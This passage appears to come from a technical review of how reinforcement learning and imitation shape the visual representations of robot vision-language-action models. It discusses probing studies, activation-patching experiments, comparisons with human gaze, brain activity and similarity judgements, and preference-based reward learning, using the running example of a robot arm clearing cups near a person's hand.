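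In FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes, and the probes predicted the number of holes, from 0 to 8. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, they predicted the number of boxes, from 1 to 7. Guessing would score about 11% in FrozenLake and 14% in Sokoban. The table shows the range of encoder accuracy over training and the change in the language layers. The last row is for Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer model than the Qwen2.5-VL-3B in the other rows.

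| Game | Encoder | Middle language layer | Last language layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 65.6–68.9% | 80.6% → 91.7% | 80.6% → 85.6% |
| Sokoban | 20.7–23.6% | 47.9% → 63.6% | 46.4% → 60.7% |
| FrozenLake, newer model | 70.6–74.4% | 78.9% → 85.0% | 88.9% → 91.7% |

Encoder accuracy showed no upward trend, while accuracy in the language layers rose, mostly early in training. Accuracy was already higher in the language layers than in the encoder before reinforcement learning began. The language layers receive the picture only through the encoder, so they can't contain more information about it. Their higher scores must mean that they arrange the information so that a small classifier can read it more easily. The 21% score at the Sokoban encoder is therefore weak evidence that the encoder lacks information about the boxes.

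Before reinforcement learning, the older model answered 28.9% of questions about the number of holes correctly, while a probe on its middle layer scored 80.6%. This gap slightly overstates how much available information the model failed to use, because the probe had been trained for this question on 720 labelled pictures and the model had not. Still, when the researchers biased this model's attention towards the image, its accuracy rose to 33.9%, while the same bias towards the text lowered it to 23.3%. Reinforcement learning shifted attention slightly towards the image. The average image token, the model's unit of visual input, received 0.340 times the overall average attention before training and 0.358 times afterwards.

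The flat encoder scores would mean little if the encoder was frozen during training, as encoders often are. *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization* (2025) describes up to 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a larger model from the same family, with the vision encoder frozen throughout. Zhang and colleagues list their learning rates and batch sizes but don't specify whether reinforcement learning could update the encoder. The small fluctuations in the scores don't show whether it did. The whole range on FrozenLake, from 65.6% to 68.9%, amounts to six of the 180 test pictures, and retraining the probe from new random weights could produce that much variation on a frozen encoder.

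If the encoder was frozen, the result shows only that the language layers can improve without changes to the encoder. If it was trainable, the result suggests that better vision would have done little to increase reward in these games.

By contrast, both supervised training and reinforcement learning changed the encoders' representations in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, and reinforcement learning produced stronger ones. The study's main method, DPO, trains a model to prefer better answers over worse ones. Feedback on answers about pictures may require more of the vision encoder than a reward for finishing a game does. A robot's success-or-failure reward is more like the game reward than like this feedback.

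### Where the gain is stored in a VLA

*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* describes simulated experiments on robot policies, mainly π0.5 and two versions of GR00T, a family of robot models from NVIDIA. Each model has an action expert that starts with random numbers and, over a few steps, refines them into a short sequence of movements. Small components called timestep modules adjust the expert's activations based on the current refinement step. Their only input is the step number, so they get no information about the image, the instruction or the robot's progress.

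In π0.5, part of this adjustment is

$$z=(1+s)\odot \bar h+b$$

where $\bar h$ is a list of the expert's activations, rescaled to a standard size, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The timestep modules supply the scale $s$ and the shift $b$. Suppose one activation is 0.5 when a hand is present. A scale of 1 doubles it and a scale of −1 erases it, whatever the picture shows.

After reinforcement learning, the researchers restored some parts of the policies to their earlier state. If the success rate does not drop, the changes to those parts were not needed for the gain.

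| Model and tasks | Before reinforcement learning | After | Only the timestep modules changed | Only attention and feed-forward layers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 87.7% | 96.5% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| π0.5, ManiSkill | 42.2% | 89.1% | 87.5% | 49.4% |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 42.8% | 69.2% | 69.6% | 54.6% |
| π0.5, CALVIN | 61.8% | 87.7% | 87.0% | 62.7% |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO | 54.4% | 90.3% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
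| GR00T N1.6, one group of LIBERO tasks | 75.6% | 85.0% | 84.8% | 84.6% |

In π0.5, the changes to the timestep modules alone preserve 84% of the gain on LIBERO and nearly all of it on the other three benchmarks, although these modules make up only 28% of the action expert. This result doesn't hold for VLAs in general. In GR00T N1.5, the changes to the timestep modules alone preserve 19% of the gain and the changes to the other layers alone preserve 10%, so most of the improvement needs both. In GR00T N1.6, either set of changes is nearly enough by itself.

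The training method left reward little chance to teach π0.5 anything about vision. The experiments follow *π_RL*, in which Chen and colleagues freeze the vision-language model and train only the action expert, partly to save memory. For π0.5, the critic takes its input from the frozen model, so its errors can't change the encoder either. The replacement experiments show where in the expert the gain is stored, but they can't show whether reward would have changed the encoder if the encoder had not been frozen.

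The timestep modules can still affect how the robot uses what it sees. They make the same change for every image, so they can't respond to a hand, but they can amplify or suppress activations that respond to one. Later layers may then respond differently, and the effect can vary from image to image.

A probing experiment suggests that reinforcement learning built on what the policy already represented. The researchers measured the activations of the policy from before reinforcement learning, along the directions in which training moved the shift vectors, and trained a probe to predict from these measurements whether an episode would succeed. Given one successful and one failed episode from tasks it had not trained on, the probe ranked the successful one higher at least 98.6% of the time on LIBERO and ManiSkill, and 74.2% of the time on MetaWorld.

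Nudging the reward-trained policy's activations along these directions raised success by another 2 to 4 percentage points, while random nudges of the same size gave little or no benefit. This confirms that the policy uses the directions. However, the probe predicts the task's own success measure, so the same directions may well not separate episodes in which the arm bumps someone from episodes in which it doesn't.

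### What imitation had already changed

Before reinforcement learning begins, imitation training has already altered what a VLA learned from web images and text. In *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025) examined the vision encoders of OpenVLA and π0 using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. After ordinary imitation training on robot data, the encoders' representations separated the categories less clearly.

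Grover and colleagues tried to preserve the pretrained features by using two copies of the encoder, one frozen and one trainable. This alone raised OpenVLA's success rate from 35.0% to 55.6% in simulated scenes that resembled its training data. Their full method also represents actions as strings of digits and mixes image-and-text tasks into the training. With randomised backgrounds, lighting and camera positions, OpenVLA succeeded 52.4% of the time after ordinary training, 73.1% with the other two changes and 76.6% with all three, so adding the frozen copy to the other changes gained only 3.5 percentage points. The researchers kept a trainable copy because earlier work had found that robots performed worse when the encoder was completely frozen, so the pretrained features alone are evidently not ideal for control.

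*Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) tracks π0 throughout fine-tuning. Before imitation training, activations form clear clusters by task. Training on actions alone gradually erodes this structure, and policies that retain more of it tend to do better in unfamiliar conditions. The structure also correlates with success in individual trials. Because these findings are correlational, preserving the clusters might not be enough to improve the robot's performance.

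*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) found milder changes when comparing π0-FAST, a relative of π0, before and after fine-tuning on a particular set of robot recordings. Almost all of the largest changes involved the units that the model uses to write out actions, while those associated with ordinary words changed only modestly. But the model had already trained on robot data before this fine-tuning, so the comparison misses any disruption from the first switch to robotics. The paper also examined the language model's feed-forward layers, not the vision encoder.

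These studies suggest that moving from web data to robot data changes a VLA's features more than later fine-tuning does. No experiment here measured the same encoder after pretraining, after imitation and after reinforcement learning, which would be a much better test. In the closest comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained their model either by imitation on 2,400 expert games or by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised its scores on questions about the pictures by up to about 11 points, while imitation did not improve them.

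### Pasting one task into another

Grant and colleagues tested what a VLA's late layers contain. They recorded a policy's activations while it did one task, then gave it a different scene and instruction and overwrote its activations with the recording at every moment. If those layers stored the task as an idea, such as "put the soup in the basket", the arm should carry it out with the objects in the new scene. If they stored a movement to particular places, the arm should repeat the old path.

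With π0.5, the arm repeated the old path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes and completed the new task in 2.6%. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect. The old movement prevailed much less often with SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%). GR00T's figure fell to 6.7% when the researchers compared the speed and direction of the hand.

They repeated the test with π0.5 on a physical UR10e arm, using two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking two blocks. With the stacking activations pasted in, the arm stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 trials despite an instruction to move the toy. With the toy activations pasted in and an instruction to stack the blocks, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 trials. It never did the wrong task without the intervention. The researchers then moved the relevant object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm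 went to the old position and closed its gripper on empty air or on whatever else was there.

Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies learn movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this is why small changes to a scene can make them fail. The intervention is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the numbers, because it overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. Those layers would probably contain a nearly finished movement plan in any policy, including one that had used its camera well. Without the intervention, the physical arm did go to the displaced object, so the policy had computed the coordinates in its late layers from the current image.

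Their results also suggest that the vision-language part chooses the goal and the action expert works out the movement, a finding that bears more directly on reinforcement learning. In SmolVLA, pasting activations into the action expert reproduced the old movement in 78.6% of cases and sent the arm to the wrong places. Pasting them into the vision-language part reproduced it in only 25.6% and mostly made the arm stall. When the researchers gave no instruction, editing the vision-language part at the positions that normally hold one restored the choice of goal in four of the five VLAs.

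If this division holds for π0.5, training only the action expert will mostly improve movement. The results in *π_RL* fit this. Reward training improved success on familiar tasks in altered scenes, but success on MetaWorld tasks the robot had not practised fluctuated with no clear gain.

### Does late reinforcement learning inherit the gaps?

*π_RL* and the method by Xu and colleagues freeze the encoder, so reinforcement learning cannot change its representation. *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a more extreme method, in which reinforcement learning trains only a small policy that picks the starting noise from which a frozen π0.5 generates movement. Other methods, such as the one by Amin and colleagues, let reward influence the encoder indirectly.

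If an inherited encoder is frozen and produces the same output whether or not a hand is in the image, the robot can't learn to tell the two cases apart. But if the output differs and the action expert doesn't use the difference, reinforcement learning can correct the fault, provided that the reward penalises contact. Part of the improvement that Zhang and colleagues measured was of this kind. A weak signal in a VLA's last layer doesn't necessarily prevent such a correction, because the action expert may also use earlier layers, as π0.5's does by drawing on every layer of the vision-language model.

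Freezing a pretrained encoder can also protect the visitor. If the encoder already distinguishes hands from bags of flour, it will keep doing so even when the reward omits hands, and a later team could train a more careful policy on top of it.

A policy can still learn new shortcuts when its encoder is frozen. In Chen and colleagues' ManiSkill results, π0.5 had an average success rate of 37.3% across five visual changes before reinforcement learning, a relative drop of 7% from its rate in familiar scenes. Afterwards it averaged 66.2%, a relative drop of 27% from its new rate in familiar scenes. For π0, the drop grew from 12% to 23%. Both policies succeeded more often in every condition after training, but they became more sensitive to appearance even though their encoders hadn't changed. The action expert must have come to rely more on features of the familiar scenes that the encoder already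 supplied.

So the inference is sound for frozen encoders, plausible for encoders that get only a weak training signal from reward, and doubtful for methods that train the whole model on visual feedback. These experiments didn't test whether current VLAs have gaps that matter to bystanders. Their probes tested for card values, holes, boxes, household objects, instructions and task success, and CIFAR-10 has no category for people. An engineer with access to a VLA's weights could probe its encoder for bare and gloved hands near a cup, before and after each stage of training. The engineer could then paste the activations from a scene with a hand into a scene without one to see whether the arm responds.

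## Comparisons with human gaze, brain activity and similarity judgements

A probe detects only the facts that an engineer thought to test for, but people's behaviour can point to others that matter. If people clearing a table keep glancing at a visitor's hand, their eye movements show that the hand matters to the job as they understand it. Researchers can then check whether that part of the image also affects a robot's network. They have made similar comparisons with brain scans and with people's judgements of which pictures are alike. Most of this work used video games or photographs rather than robots.

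### Where Atari players and Atari agents look

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared expert players with agents that had learned six Atari games from pixels and score, using PPO. An agent has no eyes to track, so the researchers made saliency maps, which show how much each part of the image affects the network's output. They blurred one small patch at a time and measured how far the network's last activations moved:

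$$S(i,j)=\tfrac12\,\lVert \pi_u(I)-\pi_u(\Phi(I,i,j))\rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the original image, $\Phi(I,i,j)$ is the same image blurred around position $(i,j)$, and $\pi_u$ is the list of numbers that the network converts into action probabilities. If blurring the ball in Breakout changes these numbers a lot, the ball gets a high score. The researchers then scaled each map so that its values added up to 1.

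The human data came from an eye-tracking dataset in which experts played nearly frame by frame, with enough time to look before acting. Agents often get into trouble that experts avoid, so the dataset had no gaze recordings for many of the agents' situations. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict where an expert would look. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.562 with real gaze on held-out data, which they consider high for this kind of task. The comparisons below use this predicted gaze.

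They compared the maps in two ways. The correlation coefficient treats a region that only the agent responds to and a region that only the person looks at as equally serious mismatches. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence mainly penalises an agent for missing what the person looks at. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_k Q_k\log\frac{Q_k}{P_k}$$

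where $Q_k$ and $P_k$ are the human's and the agent's shares of attention on patch $k$. Guo and colleagues wanted this second measure because people can keep track of things without looking at them, so an agent that responds to extra regions may not be wrong. An invented example with the cup-clearing arm shows the difference.

| Share of attention on | Person | Robot that spreads its attention | Robot that misses the hand |
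|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Hand | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Tablecloth | 0 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Wall | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Correlation with the person (higher is better) | | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | | 0.51 | 1.32 |

The two robots correlate almost equally with the person, but only the KL divergence shows that one of them almost ignores the hand.

During training, the average correlation between the agents' maps and the human maps rose from 0.170 to 0.320. Untrained networks start above zero because even random weights respond to conspicuous parts of an image. Within each game, similarity to human attention correlated with the agent's score, at 0.813 on average. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate whether or not one affects the other. However, similarity to a map of motion in the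 image correlated less well with the score (0.404). The researchers also compared finished agents trained with different algorithms and found a correlation of 0.631 between similarity to human attention and score. Better agents seem to depend on more of what experts look at, though a correlation of 0.320 is a modest match.

One experiment varied the discount factor, which sets how much future reward counts. The agents' maps were most like human gaze at 0.9. At 0.9999, the Breakout agent's map centred on the display of remaining lives, which matters only in the long run and which people rarely look at. In Seaquest, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 responded to an approaching enemy, while one with the default of 0.99 attended to the oxygen bar. The 0.9 agent scored 15% higher. A designer who adjusts the discount factor to improve performance may also change which parts of the scene influence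 the robot.

### Missed enemies and bad moves

Guo and colleagues also used human attention to sort the agents' mistakes. For each of five games, they collected 100 frames from just before an agent lost a life and compared the agent's map with the predicted human map. They concluded that the agent had failed to attend to something important if the match was worse than in ordinary frames, and that it had attended to the right things but chosen the wrong move if the match was better.

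The clearest failure of attention was in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploring rooms full of hazards. The match between the agents' maps and human gaze fell before the agents died, and in one example the agent's map left out an enemy that a person would watch. In Ms. Pac-Man, the match rose before the agents died. The agent's output depended on the approaching ghost, where a person would also look, but the agent still ran into it.

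This resembles the split between recognition regret and decision regret, but it is less precise because the maps measure effects on the network's last activations. An enemy could be missing from the map because the encoder dropped it or because later layers did not use it. The Ms. Pac-Man result could also arise because a ghost right beside the player is hard to overlook, so the human and agent maps may agree in dangerous moments whatever causes the mistake.

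The researchers then showed the agents frames from late game stages that the agents had never reached. The match dropped significantly in Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite, perhaps because these frames contained new objects. In one frame, the agent responded to a familiar ladder but not to an unfamiliar enemy. The match did not fall in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, where later stages have the same objects in greater numbers and at higher speeds. If robots behave similarly, an arm trained only around cups might respond weakly when a human hand first appears.

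### Saliency maps suggest causes without establishing them

A year earlier, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had criticised how researchers use such maps. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that rested on saliency maps. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence. To see how well such claims hold up, they tested three of their own in versions of Atari games that let them move objects around.

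In Breakout, agents knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and saliency maps often highlight the tunnel. To test whether the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks and tunnel sideways and recomputed the map. The tunnel became less salient when moved left and more salient when moved right. An agent that had learned about tunnels in general should have responded to them in either place.

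In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers altered the display during play, for example by freezing it or showing random numbers. Every alteration changed the agent's reward, typically because it died early, so the display did affect how it played. But the score's saliency hardly changed, and it poorly predicted how much each alteration harmed the agent. The researchers also found no substantial relationship between enemies' saliency and their distance from the player, although enemies had seemed more salient when they were close.

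Blurring produces images that the game never would, so a network's response to them may reveal little about normal play. Agents with similar maps can also have different goals. Guo and colleagues trained five agents for each game that differed only in their random seeds, and the agents' maps correlated 0.924 with one another. Yet Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents differing only in their seeds could prefer different objects, although they used other games.

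For the cup-clearing arm, a bright spot over the visitor's hand could mean that the arm avoids hands, that it avoids the left side of the table, or that it is about to push the hand away. Moving the hand and watching how the arm responds would help to distinguish these explanations. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps this way, as a source of hypotheses to test by experiment, and Guo and colleagues accept this point.

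### Training robots on human gaze

Gaze data can also support experiments that change a network's attention and measure the effect on its success. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did this with real robots. Twenty people produced 12,000 demonstrations by steering a two-armed ALOHA robot through 40 tasks while watching its camera feed on a screen. An eye tracker recorded their gaze 300 times a second. The operators saw one camera view at a time, so the researchers used the cameras' positions and matching image details to work out where each gaze point fell in the other views.

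They then trained π0.5 by imitation, with an extra term in its training objective:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{action}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,S)$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{action}}$ is the usual error in reproducing the demonstrated movements. $G$ is the share of human gaze on each image patch, and $S$ is the share of attention that one layer of the model gives to that patch when it combines the image with the instruction. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence again, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The robot needs no gaze data after training.

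Gaze training raised average success from 48.1% to 58.6% across 18 real tasks with 100 trials each. Every task improved, with gains from 3 points (hammering a nail) to 25 points (putting a cup on a plate). The method also raised OpenVLA's success on six real tasks from 45.2% to 55.7%, and it worked in simulation.

Half the real trials used changed scenes, in which the objects had moved, nearby objects looked different or there was new clutter. Gaze training raised success by 10 points in these trials and by 11 points in the familiar scenes. The robot therefore became better at its tasks in general, but changing the scene still lowered its success by about as much as it did without gaze training.

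Any extra pressure on attention might have helped, so the researchers compared several targets on six of the tasks.

| Attention target during training | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Equal attention to every patch | 49.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Gaze estimated by an existing model | 67.2% |
| Recorded human gaze | 73.5% |

These controls are good evidence that the content of the gaze data caused the improvement, but not that the robot had to see as a person does. Operators mostly look at the object they are about to grasp or the place where it will go, and hand-drawn outlines of those things might have worked equally well. The estimated gaze, which involved no eye tracking of the operators, gave more than half the benefit.

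Stronger pressure to match human gaze also lowered average success. The best result came with $\lambda$ at 0.001. Average success fell to 58.0% at 0.01, slightly below training without gaze, and to 38.0% at 10.

None of the 18 tasks involved a person near the arm, and the method could conceivably make the model attend less to one. The model's shares of attention add up to 1, so more attention to the cup means less for everything else. If no demonstration includes anyone nearby, the model can't learn from operators' gaze that a person's hand is important. A team could fix this by recording demonstrations with people near the arm. Pani and colleagues used only imitation learning, so their results don't show whether later reinforcement learning would preserve the trained attention.

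### Predicting brain activity from a network

Gaze shows where people look but little about how they interpret what they see. Brain scans offer some evidence about this interpretation. Researchers record a person's brain activity during a game, run the same game images through a network, and fit a weighted sum of the network's activations to predict the activity at each point in the brain. They then test the predictions on held-out recordings. If the predictions are accurate, the activations contain some of the same information as the brain activity.

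Cross and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of people playing Atari games, and Guo and colleagues cite this work as a sign that deep reinforcement learning can produce biologically plausible representations. For *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022) trained mice and artificial agents on the same task. They found that the best agent's representations of value and action closely resembled activity in the posterior parietal cortex, a region that helps turn sensation into movement.

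More recent work also includes models trained on images and text. *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans of 32 people playing six Atari-style games. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual activity across the whole cortex.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
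|---|---|
| Image-language model, game images only | 0.029 |
| Image-language model, also asked what to do in the game | 0.047 |
| EMPA, a program that learns explicit rules of the game | 0.013 |
| DDQN, a reinforcement learning agent | 0.005 |

These correlations are all very small. A correlation of 0.029 corresponds to less than 0.1% of the variation in brain activity, and 0.047 to about 0.2%. Low values are not surprising, because brain scans are noisy and the average includes many regions that may have little to do with the game. Averaging only over points where the correlation exceeded 0.05 gave 0.131 for the image-language model without a prompt, 0.112 for EMPA and 0.094 for DDQN. The ranking stayed the same, but the differences looked much less pronounced.

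The comparison with DDQN is also uneven. Oota and colleagues used hidden activations for the image-language model, thousands of numbers computed from each set of images, but for DDQN they used summaries of the actions it took. Reducing the image-language model to eight numbers barely lowered its score (0.021), so the quantity of data doesn't explain the gap. A record of button presses contains little of what an agent's encoder computed from the screen, so DDQN's 0.005 doesn't measure how closely a representation learned from reward resembles the brain's.

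Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel (2026), in *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*, did use hidden layers. They scanned 23 people playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Enduro, and compared how well three agents from the DQN family predicted the players' brain activity. All three did significantly better than chance in visual, parietal and movement-related regions. The correlations are hard to compare with those of Oota and colleagues because the players, games and methods differ, but reward-trained networks clearly share some information with the brain.

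An agent's skill at the game was a poor indicator of how well it predicted brain activity. In Breakout, the basic DQN averaged 43 points, the human players 70 and another agent, Ape-X, 470, yet Ape-X predicted brain activity hardly better than the basic DQN. The best predictor was SEED, which averaged 768 points and has a memory of earlier frames. Haberland and colleagues think this memory may explain SEED's advantage, which was largest in brain regions for planning and control. But SEED had also trained on about 50 times as many frames as Ape-X, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

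### Which picture is the odd one out?

Similarity judgements can also show how people group things. In an odd-one-out test, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that belongs least. For a network, researchers find the two pictures with the most similar representations and take the third as its choice. Random guessing would match a person's answer a third of the time.

If the pictures show a bare hand, a hand in a blue glove and a blue cup, most people would presumably pick the cup as the odd one out. The encoder that learned to respond to blue gloves would pair the gloved hand with the cup and pick the bare hand. Like the similarity analysis described earlier, this test can miss information that a policy could still use.

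Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, gave such tests to widely used vision models. The models did worst when the three pictures came from very different categories. On these questions, they matched people's majority choice between 36% and 57% of the time, while people agreed with one another about 62% of the time. One model placed lizards near plants and fruit, apparently because of their texture, colour or background.

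To correct this, the researchers fitted a "teacher" model to an existing set of human judgements, used it to label a much larger set of photographs, and fine-tuned the other models on those labels. Agreement on the broad categories rose to between 66% and 69%. This agreement could exceed that between people because a majority choice is more predictable than one person's answer. The fine-tuned models also became better at ordinary vision tasks. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons when they learned categories from a single example each, and it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen to fool image classifiers.

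These models were not trained by reinforcement learning, and the researchers tested them on image classification rather than robot control. The result is still encouraging for teams that start from a pretrained encoder, because it suggests that a modest number of human judgements can correct some misleading groupings before robot training begins. It is unknown whether those corrections would last through imitation and reinforcement learning.

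### Human similarities and human values

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024), presented at NeurIPS, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths asked whether an agent that groups things as people do learns more safely what people approve of. The experiment used 50 written descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or asking a police officer for directions. One group of people rated how ethical each action was, from 0 to 100, and another rated how similar the actions were.

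The agent then learned by trial and error. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose from a selection of actions and received a reward close to the human rating of its choice. These selections included only 25 of the 50 actions. In a second phase, the agent chose among the other 25 without further learning. Each agent's similarity scores came from a different language model and stayed fixed, so the agents differed only in how they grouped the actions.

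The similarity between two objects in an agent's representation determines how much of what it learns about one it applies to the other. In a simplified example, a robot arm has learned only that bumping a hand gives a reward of −3, where 0 is neutral, and it predicts other rewards by multiplying that value by similarity. If its representation gives hands and elbows a similarity of 0.8, it predicts 0.8 × −3 = −2.4 for bumping an elbow and avoids doing so without having to try it first. If the similarity is only 0.1, the prediction is −0.3, and the arm may have to hit an elbow to learn to avoid it. If the same representation gives hands and bags of flour a similarity of 0.8, the arm will be needlessly careful around flour.

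Agents whose similarity judgements were closer to people's generally received more reward. For the ethics ratings, the rank correlation between human-likeness and average reward was 0.36 in the learning phase and 0.63 in the second phase, which used new actions. More human-like agents also chose fewer bad actions (those rated below 50) in the second phase, with a correlation of −0.69. The pattern held for most of the ten values tested, including fairness and honesty. It did not hold for judgements of how difficult an action was, where more human-like agents did no better with new actions.

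The evidence on safety during learning is more mixed. For four of the ten values, including ethics and compassion, the more human-like agents chose slightly more bad actions while they were learning. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra choices were mostly just below the cut-off, while severely bad choices became rarer. This is a reasonable defence, but it also means the count of bad actions was not a very good measure of harm.

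A control experiment helps show the size of the effect. It compared an agent that used the human similarity ratings with one that judged actions similar if their descriptions had similar lengths. The table shows the average number of bad choices in 1,000 learning steps. When the reward was text length, a bad choice was an action with a short description.

| What the reward measured | Human similarities | Length similarities |
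|---|---|---|
| How ethical people found the action | 38 | 594 |
| Length of the description | 72 | 31 |

Using human similarity judgements greatly improved performance on human values but worsened it on an arbitrary goal. Length is a weak comparison, however, because it has nothing to do with ethics. In simulations, agents with sufficiently distorted similarities did worse than an agent that used none.

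The experiment involved no images, movement or learning of the representation itself. The human similarity ratings may also have reflected some ethical judgement, since people could rate two thefts as similar partly because both are wrong. When the researchers let nine chat models choose actions directly, most averaged less than one bad choice, so human-likeness made little further difference. Those models had already been trained extensively on human preferences, whereas a robot's vision encoder usually has not.

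### Is human-like vision necessary or sufficient?

An agent can see as people do and still not serve their interests. The Ms. Pac-Man agent responded to the ghost and still ran into it. In the control experiment by Wynn and colleagues, the agent that used human similarity judgements also learned reasonably well to prefer long descriptions when the reward favoured them. A human-like representation helps an agent learn whatever it is rewarded for, even if only cups earn points. Wynn and colleagues describe such representations as helpful but not sufficient.

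A robot doesn't seem to need humanlike vision in every case to serve people's interests. An arm that stops whenever it meets unexpected resistance gives people nearby some protection, even if it can't tell a hand from a bag of flour. Ape-X played far better than people, but it didn't resemble their brain activity more closely than a much weaker agent did. Human vision also has gaps that a robot should avoid copying. People look at one thing at a time and rely on memory for the rest, so someone absorbed in stacking cups may overlook a child's fingers at the edge of the table.

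The case for human-like representations is stronger when a robot has to learn what people mind from a few corrections. A visitor may push the arm away only once, and what the robot learns from that depends heavily on which other situations it treats as similar. Even then, the robot only needs to share the distinctions on which people's objections depend, not their whole way of seeing. A similarity score averaged over a whole image, brain or set of pictures can be high even when the robot's representation lacks one of those distinctions.

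It also matters which people the robot should resemble. The human data in these studies came from game players, robot operators and online volunteers. An operator who has to move a cup will mostly look at the cup, while a visitor would probably watch the arm.

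## Experiments that train robots on what people care about

An operator's gaze helps show which objects matter to a task, but not whether a visitor would prefer the arm to go around their hand. People have to express these preferences in other ways, such as by comparing videos of a robot, correcting it in words, or deciding in advance which events count as harmful. Researchers then turn this input into a reward or a limit and train the robot on it.

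### Learning a representation from ranked videos

The usual way to train a robot on people's comparisons of videos is to first train a reward model, a network that scores images so that the videos people prefer get higher totals. The robot then learns by reinforcement learning to raise that score. The reward model must learn both which parts of the image matter and how much each is worth from the same few comparisons. RAPL, the method introduced in *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023), uses the comparisons only to learn which parts matter.

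RAPL uses a different definition of alignment from the linear-recovery score described earlier. For any three videos $i$, $j$ and $k$, an encoder implies an answer to the question of whether $i$ is more like $j$ or more like $k$. All of its answers together form a set:

$$S_\phi=\{(i,j,k):\ d(\phi(i),\phi(j))<d(\phi(i),\phi(k))\}$$

Here $\phi(i)$ is the list of representations of the frames in video $i$, and $d$ measures the distance between two such lists. The robot's encoder is aligned with a person to the extent that its set of triplets matches the person's. Nobody can collect every triplet, so RAPL uses a sample. A person ranks three videos from best to worst, and the method assumes that the best is more like the second than like the worst.

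The distance comes from optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to turn one collection into another. It gives every frame in a video equal weight and pairs the frames of one video with those of the other so that the total difference between paired representations is as small as possible. Two videos can therefore be close even if the same things happen at different moments. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, then converts distances into the probability of the person's answer:

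$$P(j\text{ is closer to }i\text{ than }k\text{ is})=\frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)}+e^{-d(i,k)}}$$

Training adjusts the encoder to make the answers that people gave more probable.

Suppose a visitor ranks three videos of the cup-clearing arm, each three frames long. In videos A and B the arm goes around the visitor's hand. In C it pushes through the hand in the middle frame, and the visitor ranks C last. The encoder's first number measures the cup's progress towards the tray. Over the three frames, it is 0, 0.5 and 1 in A and C, and 0, 0.4 and 1 in B. A second number, if the encoder has one, is above zero while the arm touches the hand.

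| Encoder | Distance from A to B | Distance from A to C | Probability of the visitor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup only | 0.033 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Cup, and 1 for touching the hand | 0.033 | 0.333 | 0.57 |
| Cup, and 10 for touching the hand | 0.033 | 3.333 | 0.96 |

The cup-only encoder assigns the visitor's answer a probability slightly below 50%, so training pushes the encoder to represent the hand and then to give the hand more weight.

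After this stage, RAPL freezes the encoder and uses it to compute a reward. It pairs the frames of the robot's latest attempt with those of a video that the person liked, and the reward for each frame is

$$r(o_t)=-\sum_{t'}\mu_{t,t'}\;c\big(\phi(o_t),\phi(o^{+}_{t'})\big)$$

where $\mu_{t,t'}$ is how much of frame $t$ the method pairs with frame $t'$ of the preferred video, and $c$ is the difference between their representations. With the third encoder in the table and A as the preferred video, the middle frame of C earns −3.3 and its other frames earn 0. The arm gets a penalty for touching the hand without anyone having written one.

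### Results on a simulated arm

Tian and colleagues started from a ResNet-18 encoder pretrained on photographs and trained only a final layer with 32 outputs. They used 150 ranked triplets and 10 preferred demonstrations. In a simple two-dimensional world, where the user wanted the robot to stay out of a forbidden zone, the robot succeeded about 80% of the time, as often as a robot trained on the user's true reward. A reward trained to recognise progress in 500 demonstrations gave high scores to robots that cut through the zone, because they got closer to the goal.

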